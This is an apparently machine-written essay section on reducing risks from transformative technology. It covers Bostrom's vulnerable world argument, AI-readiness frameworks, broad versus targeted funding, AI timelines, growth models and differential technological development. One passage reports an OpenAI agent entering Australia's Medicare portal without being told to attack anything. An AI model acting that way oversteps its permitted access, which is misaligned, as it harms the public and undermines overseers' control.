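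Ordinary regulators might not be enough for some future technologies, however well they work. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they need material that is very hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, then even if things had gone fairly well, many cities would have been lost and governments would have turned to extreme surveillance.

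Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

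The argument challenges the hope that better-educated or kinder people will make technology safe. Bostrom considers changing people's motives and finds it a weak protection. If one person anywhere can destroy civilisation, reducing the number of people who want to isn't enough. He estimates that halving that number would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. That range covers about four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers shifts the danger by only 0.3 of one power (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3). If every power of ten is equally likely, the reduction is about 0.3 / 4, or 7.5%.

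Better motives also help little if a harmful technology is profitable. Bostrom imagines an action that saves a person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt enough people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting enough of them took a saving of 2% instead of 1%, the change would help only if the saving was between 1% and 2%.

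He concludes that a general defence would need two institutions that don't exist. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI programs search the recordings for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to prevent wars and arms races between great powers, and to deal with countries that refuse to police their own people.

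On this view, a stable and well-educated democracy could itself be the danger. Bostrom compares a country that refuses to monitor its citizens, even one that is otherwise well governed, to a "failed state" that shelters pirates. He also notes that strong states can make wars worse, since the deadliest wars depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting people.

Like Caplan, Bostrom accepts that a despot could exploit such powers, and he leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh that danger. For biology he also suggests narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He argues for acting early because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.

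The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, societies have much less reason to accept such dangerous institutions. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously but wants to keep the benefits of a liberal society. He suggests changing incentives so that companies gain from developing protective technology sooner than dangerous technology, perhaps by taxing the dangers of AI. He also points out that whether a pathogen can cause a catastrophe depends partly on people's immunity. A society that can produce vaccines quickly and cheaply may be safe from a pathogen that would devastate another.

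In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds two proposals to Bostrom's. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, and so identify dangerous ones before anyone invents them. Governments could also resist totalitarianism, which he thinks drives some of its victims and followers to want destruction. If so, mass surveillance might create some of the people it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. Because she is fictional, her case isn't evidence of how often this happens.

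Bostrom's argument is most convincing as a warning that education and political stability can't guarantee safety if a single person can cause a catastrophe. It makes a much weaker case for mass surveillance, because near-perfect policing would need near-perfect institutions to control the police. The FAA's failure with the 737 MAX shows that even a respected regulator can come to rely on the people it is supposed to check.

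### Measuring whether a society is ready for AI

Some researchers have tried to identify less drastic capacities that a society needs for advanced AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Controlling a few developers will therefore become less effective, and society will also have to adapt to models that are already widely available.

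They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by training staff and limiting access to sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its computers, so that a thief can't rely on any designs they steal.

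Bernardi and his co-authors call a society resilient if it can repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, and then carry them out and check whether they work. The last step requires public understanding, capable institutions and cooperation between countries. They therefore treat education and institutions as parts of the same system and don't say which matters more. They note that it took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood, which suggests that knowledge alone protects people slowly. They don't claim that the measures in their examples would work.

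The framework by Gandhi and colleagues turns this general idea into things a government can count. Their trial on Australia found that only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity standards in 2024, and that the country didn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In a small survey in Queensland, only two of six hospitals had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year.

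Some of the other evidence was rough. The trial used the number of software developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, in place of the number of cybersecurity specialists. One entry was a B-minus from the AI model Claude. Many of the biological figures came from the Global Health Security Index, whose ability to predict COVID-19 deaths is still disputed. Gandhi and colleagues present their choice of indicators as provisional and call the framework a preliminary input to other assessments.

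The trial also covered only deliberate attacks, because the researchers found that loss of control over AI was not yet defined well enough to measure. The following year, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal although nobody had told it to attack anything. Better cybersecurity might have kept it out, but a government could score well against human attackers and still have no plan for an incident like that.

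*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), a preprint, tests education and government capacity separately, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The title refers to Chinese emperors who kept the formal right to decide while their ministers controlled what they read. Niu worries that AI systems and digital bureaucracy could put modern leaders in a similar position by dealing with problems before anyone in authority hears of them.

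When a country's score for education and skills rose, its share of workers with AI skills tended to rise the next year. When its government put more services online, the country became less likely to have any AI incident recorded in a public database that relies mostly on news reports. A rise of 0.1 in the online services score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The score had no clear link to the number of incidents per person.

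Neither main result reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second version of the incident analysis does, but it uses only six countries. We also can't infer anything about safety from the first result, because more AI specialists could prevent accidents or build more systems that have them. The second result could mean that capable governments have fewer failures, that they settle complaints quietly, or that journalists in those countries report less. Niu favours the explanation that failures become less visible, but describes the analysis as a check on whether the theory is plausible, not as a measure of safety.

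An institution can therefore make errors harder to correct, the opposite of what NASA's reporting system does for pilots. Niu gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent people on welfare demands for money that many of them did not owe. Recipients had to prove the demands wrong, which made errors hard to challenge, and the scheme went on for years. Australia had capable officials, free elections and a well-educated public throughout.

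The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries' readiness for advanced AI on 22 indicators, using publicly available information. Most countries had official bodies in place and were fairly well prepared on paper, but were weaker at testing models and checking companies' compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and even an official reporting system may go unused. The organisation, which is based in China, doesn't present its assessment as a ranking.

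Nobody has yet shown that countries with higher scores on any of these measures suffer less harm from AI. To test this, researchers would have to score many countries in advance and then compare what happened to them, as they did with pandemic preparedness. They would also need a reliable count of incidents, which is hard to get because the countries that look hardest for incidents may well record the most. For example, pilots and other aviation staff sent NASA a few thousand reports a year in the late 1970s and around 100,000 a year four decades later, even though flying had become far safer.

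## Is promoting peace and education a good way to reduce these risks?

Peace and education may make a society much safer, but governments already spend enormous sums on them, so the next million dollars might reduce the risks of transformative technology more if it went to something else. The case for funding them also depends on how soon the money would have an effect and whether it would speed up dangerous technologies along with everything else.

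### Broad and targeted efforts

In the talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) contrasted targeted work on specific challenges with broad efforts to improve humanity's capacity to deal with whatever comes. Beckstead's thesis from the same year places examples along this spectrum. Better education for talented young people is at the broad end, stopping an asteroid is at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is in between. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, was clearly targeted.

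*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an EA Forum reference entry last edited in 2022, separates two things people tend to confuse, the number of routes from an effort to its result and the number of steps in each route. Handing out mosquito nets saves lives by one short route. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many routes, but each is long, and long routes often fail. If a route has five steps that each work 80% of the time, the whole route works about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With ten independent routes like this, the chance that at least one works is about 98%, although its effect might be tiny.

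People who favour broad efforts mostly point to how little we know about the future. The writer Brian Tomasik, whom the entry quotes, imagines someone in 1800 trying to do the most good. This person would have known nothing of game theory or computing and would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific problem, but might have guessed correctly that world peace and wisdom would matter. Gwern Branwen, another writer, imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the end of the world and spends his life studying the Devil. He would have done more good by helping the economy or science grow.

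Ord replies that earlier centuries are a misleading guide because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the 20th century. Targeted efforts had very little to address in 1500 or 1800, but today they can include guarding warheads and inspecting laboratories.

His reply works well for dangers that somebody has already identified, but less well for those nobody has thought of. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. A peace campaigner in 1930 could not have focused on preventing nuclear weapons. But a school programme started in 1938 would not have helped either, because its first pupils would still have been children in 1945.

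Beckstead later became more favourable to targeted work. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), a podcast interview, he said that broad causes are more popular and therefore less neglected. He had also expected for some time that better-informed people would have a good argument that AI was less important than it seemed, but he never heard one. He still thought that anyone who sees the future as all "unknown unknowns" should favour broad work. By then he worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded targeted work on AI and pandemics, so he was explaining a position his employer had already taken.

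Societies can prepare for unforeseen risks in ways other than promoting peace and education. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four readers of Ord's book published in 2022, recommends investing in the systems that keep people alive after any disaster, such as food, water and medicine, and in those that help them rebuild, such as energy and stored knowledge. They draw this lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, when banks needed bailouts after their own calculations of returns had led them to take huge risks. Food reserves would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, but would not stop an AI system from escaping human control.

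### What the next dollar buys

Many people who compare causes ask how big a problem is, how easily people can solve it, and how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* uses this method. It claims that preventing diarrhoea has saved as many lives as world peace would have, which suggests that a narrow measure can do as much good as a far more ambitious one.

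Neglectedness matters because people usually do the cheapest and most effective things first. According to the EA Forum entry, Ord points out that broad causes receive tens of thousands of times more money than targeted work on existential risk. He therefore thinks people should usually favour the targeted approach, even if they disagree about which is better in principle. His figure is from 2020, and spending on AI safety has grown since, so the gap is probably smaller now.

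A made-up example shows how much such a gap can matter. Suppose a broad cause gets $1 trillion a year and a targeted one gets $50 million, a ratio of 20,000 to one. Suppose also that the broad cause is far more important, so that raising its budget by 1% removes 100 times as much risk as raising the targeted cause's budget by 1%.

| | Broad cause | Targeted cause |
|---|---|---|
| Present budget | $1 trillion | $50 million |
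| Cost of a 1% increase | $10 billion | $500,000 |
| Risk removed by that increase | 100 units | 1 unit |
| Risk removed per $1 million | 0.01 units | 2 units |

An extra million dollars reduces risk 200 times as much when spent on the targeted cause as on the broad one, even though the broad cause matters more. The broad cause would have to be 20,000 times as important for the money to reduce risk equally in either. The targeted cause's advantage shrinks as its funding grows. If each 1% increase in its budget continued to have the same effect, the two causes would be equally cost-effective once that budget reached $10 billion.

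The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that a 1% increase achieves anything. A cause may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. The *Critique* objects that Ord carefully estimates the size of each existential risk but hardly tries to estimate how easily people could reduce it. It suggests that biological risks may be easier to work on than AI, because scientists understand them better and much of the remaining work is engineering and regulation.

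The example also counts only existential risk. Governments have many other reasons to fund schools and keep the peace, so this table would not justify closing a primary school to fund a pandemic laboratory. Wiblin reports that Beckstead would similarly give the American government a different list of priorities from the one he would give a young person choosing a career. The neglectedness argument applies mainly to people who can add only a limited amount of money or work, such as a donor or a new graduate.

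### Some indirect work is neglected too

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) examines how many kinds of work could greatly improve the far future. Greaves and Tarsney find the case for reducing the risks of technology directly the most robust, but they also consider indirect approaches. Better education could produce voters who demand better policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and a larger pool of scientists and officials to carry them out. Efforts to prevent great-power war could include calming regional conflicts that might spread, supporting democracy, or arranging cultural exchanges that make people more averse to fighting.

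Greaves and Tarsney think it fairly clear that promoting peace and education would lower existential risk, though they think it unclear by how much. That seems too confident about education. American surveys give little sign that schooling leads voters to agree about contested dangers, and a larger pool of scientists would include more people who can make dangerous things as well as more who guard against them.

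Greaves and Tarsney also suspect that many of these aims are so popular that extra effort would achieve very little, perhaps less than spending the same money on malaria nets. They make exceptions for long-term forecasting, which few people work on, and for health systems in poor countries, many of which are badly short of money. They cite a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to the minimum in international health rules. More than half of countries fell short of that minimum. On most of the risk estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie surveyed, the project would save more lives per dollar than malaria nets or cash for poor families, even counting only the lives saved by preventing extinction.

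Funding for peace is similarly uneven. Countries spend a great deal on armies and embassies, which they say helps keep the peace, but private money for reducing nuclear danger is scarce. The MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest private funder of that work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. A donor who wants to promote peace may therefore find neglected work by focusing on a specific problem, though the effort would then no longer be very broad.

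Greaves and Tarsney's caution also applies to targeted work. The argument they consider strongest supports moving perhaps 2% of world output, or more than $2 trillion a year, towards reducing the risks of technology. They don't think it shows that any money beyond that would be best spent there.

### Lasting effects other than survival

So far the comparison has been about preventing existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), the authors argue that people who care about the long-term future should also try to improve it in ways that don't affect whether humanity survives. They divide the effect of any action into two parts:

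*change in value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)*

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. The first half of the formula measures the action's effect on survival, and the second half measures its effect on how good the surviving world is.

MacAskill and Assadi apply this to an imagined world where terrorists could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also make the future permanently 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian control. If the original future is worth 100, the improved chance of survival adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the lower quality subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Someone who considered only survival would still choose the world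 government.

The kind of peace people promote matters too. A permanent peace enforced by a dictator could remove the danger of great-power war and still be terrible overall.

The case for education could also be stronger if what people learn now shapes values that last. Beckstead's thesis compares such lasting effects to the layout of a typewriter keyboard, which survived because so many typists had already learned it. He thought better education and moral upbringing might produce many small, lasting changes, but that nobody could predict which ones. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could soon fix some institutions and values in place for a very long time. They want people to reflect widely on moral questions before that happens.

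Greaves and Tarsney are much less sure that anyone can change values permanently. People have tried for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Extinction is permanent, but it isn't obvious how a cultural improvement could be. Most of MacAskill and Assadi's own suggestions are also quite specific. For example, they propose that treaties on the rights of digital beings expire unless governments renew them, and that countries temporarily ban claims to resources in space. These measures would need informed supporters, but a few years of public debate would produce those supporters sooner than a new school curriculum would.

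### Children who start school in 2027

A child who starts school at five in 2027 will turn 18 in 2040 and could leave university in about 2043. If she ever runs a laboratory or a regulator, it will probably be in her forties, in the 2060s. Whether that is soon enough depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, has one of the earlier forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) expected AI to be able to replace a leading AI company's programmers around the end of this decade. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate for the first general AI system was October 2032 this July. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports much later dates from a panel of experts and from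 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The survey set a demanding standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), requiring AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Median year | Age of the child |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI replaces programmers | around 2030 | about 8 |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | 2032 | 10 |
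| Superforecasters: AGI | 2047 | 25 |
| Expert panel: AGI | 2050 | 28 |

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different achievements. The last two dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and they would be somewhat later without that assumption. But the Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

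If either of the two earlier forecasts is right, reforming primary schools now can't affect how people build the first very powerful AI systems. If either of the later two is right, the children would be adults and could vote, but few would be in charge of anything. Better schooling could still help with later dangers, since nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens will probably remain threats for the rest of the century, but it is a poor way to deal with a danger that may arrive within ten years.

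Some kinds of education are much quicker. In forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave some participants less than an hour of training in probability and common errors. The trained participants' forecasts were roughly 10% more accurate than the others' for the rest of the year. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers and the questions were about the near future, so officials facing an unfamiliar technology might gain less. Even so, the training is short enough that a ministry could quickly give it to all its staff.

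Governments can also reduce the danger of war quickly if they aim to survive a crisis rather than end a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow on 20 June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. Such a line is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

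Mediation has sometimes worked within days. In December 1978, Argentina was about to invade islands at the southern tip of South America that Chile also claimed. Pope John Paul II sent a cardinal to mediate, and on 8 January the two governments promised not to use force. They took nearly six more years to sign a treaty on the border. Kyle Beardsley (2008) found in *Agreement without Peace?* that mediation helps to end international crises, but that the peace afterwards tends to be more fragile in the long run. A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if governments use it to make a technology safer.

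### Faster growth and safer growth

Peace and education probably speed up technological progress. Educated countries have more researchers, and a country at peace can spend more on them and let them work with foreigners. But war can speed up the development of particular weapons, as it did with the atomic bomb, so peace may slow some dangerous technologies. In the interview with Beckstead, Wiblin worried that whatever makes people more productive also helps those who do harm, and he suspected that much human activity is unintentionally harmful. Both thought that some broad efforts, such as improving moral values and forecasting, mostly avoid this problem.

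Beckstead was more optimistic about growth. He separated risks that build up every year from risks that come with a particular step forward. Nuclear war is mostly the first kind of risk, because a war could start in any year that countries have large arsenals. If humanity will eventually reach a safer state, getting there sooner means fewer dangerous years. The first use of a very powerful AI system is more like the second kind, and rushing it leaves people less time to prepare.

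Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell built an economic model of this question in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which developed an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner. In a simple form of the model, the yearly risk of catastrophe is

*risk = d × Aᵅ × xᵝ*

where *d* is a constant and *A* is the level of technology, which also sets how much society could consume. Society gives up part of that for safety, for example by using slower but safer methods, and *x* is the share it keeps. The exponent α measures how quickly technology adds danger, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice reduces it.

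The central idea is that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first, but a person with two cars would lose more by dying. The model represents this with a number γ, which is higher when the value of extra consumption falls faster. The table shows what the best policy would do in an already rich society when technology becomes eight times as advanced, with β and γ both set to 2 for illustration.

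| | Technology adds danger slowly (α = 1) | Technology adds danger quickly (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible consumption kept | falls to a quarter of its old level | falls to a sixteenth |
| Actual consumption | doubles | halves |
| Yearly risk | halves | doubles |

In the middle column, people give up a lot for safety and still end up richer and safer. In the last column, they give up even more, but the danger grows faster than they can control it. In this version of the model, the yearly risk eventually falls if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. It may rise first, while people are rich enough to build dangerous things but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on controlling them.

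Once the yearly risk of catastrophe is falling, faster growth can reduce the total risk. If the yearly risk is now 0.2% and halves every 50 years, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is about 13%. If technology advances twice as fast, so that the risk halves every 25 years, the chance drops to about 7%.

If there is also a dangerous step on the way, moving faster can make that step riskier. For example, if the step carries a 5% risk at the normal pace, moving twice as fast is safer overall only as long as it raises that risk to no more than about 12%.

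Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that faster growth in all technologies usually lowers the total risk, unless policy is extremely bad or speed directly adds to the danger. Both exceptions could apply to AI. The favourable result depends on somebody choosing the right amount of safety for everyone, whereas a company in a race bears the full burden of its own caution and gets only a small part of the benefit. Wealth makes safety affordable but doesn't ensure that anyone will choose it. Tepco was a rich company in a rich country, and it still built no new defences after its engineers warned of a higher tsunami.

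Greaves and Tarsney found Aschenbrenner's earlier argument inconclusive because it considers only one factor. If the danger from AI depends on the values of those in power when it arrives, and values tend to improve with time, then faster growth could be harmful by making AI arrive sooner. The model is therefore a good reason not to oppose education merely because it speeds up progress, but a weak reason to promote it as protection against AI.

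### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

General growth speeds up the development of both vaccines and engineered pathogens. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed trying to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing down dangerous ones, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development. For example, a government could fund faster vaccine production and better detection of new diseases before the tools to design a pathogen become cheap.

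The order in which technologies arrive can affect the total risk, even if they all arrive in the end. Suppose two technologies each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, but one of them, once people have survived its arrival, removes the danger from the other. The total risk is 10% if the protective technology comes first, but 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if it comes second, because humanity then has to survive both dangers.

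Bostrom's proposal doesn't require anyone to stop all progress, which would be much harder and would also delay protective technologies. But researchers often can't tell in advance whether their work will reduce the danger or add to it. The Australian scientists who made mousepox more lethal were trying to control a pest. Methods for making AI follow instructions can also make it more useful, which attracts more money to build it. Slowing down a dangerous technology is also harder if a rival country refuses to do the same, whereas a country can build better disease detectors by itself.

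Education can help change the order in which technologies arrive if it is selective. More funding for all science degrees speeds up most technologies at once, while a scholarship in vaccine research favours protective ones. Beckstead similarly suggested to Wiblin's listeners that people who wanted to reduce the danger from pandemics should take a doctorate in immunology or vaccine development, or a fellowship at a centre for health security. Someone who began such a fellowship in 2027 could be working on the problem within a few years, much sooner than a child who started school that year.
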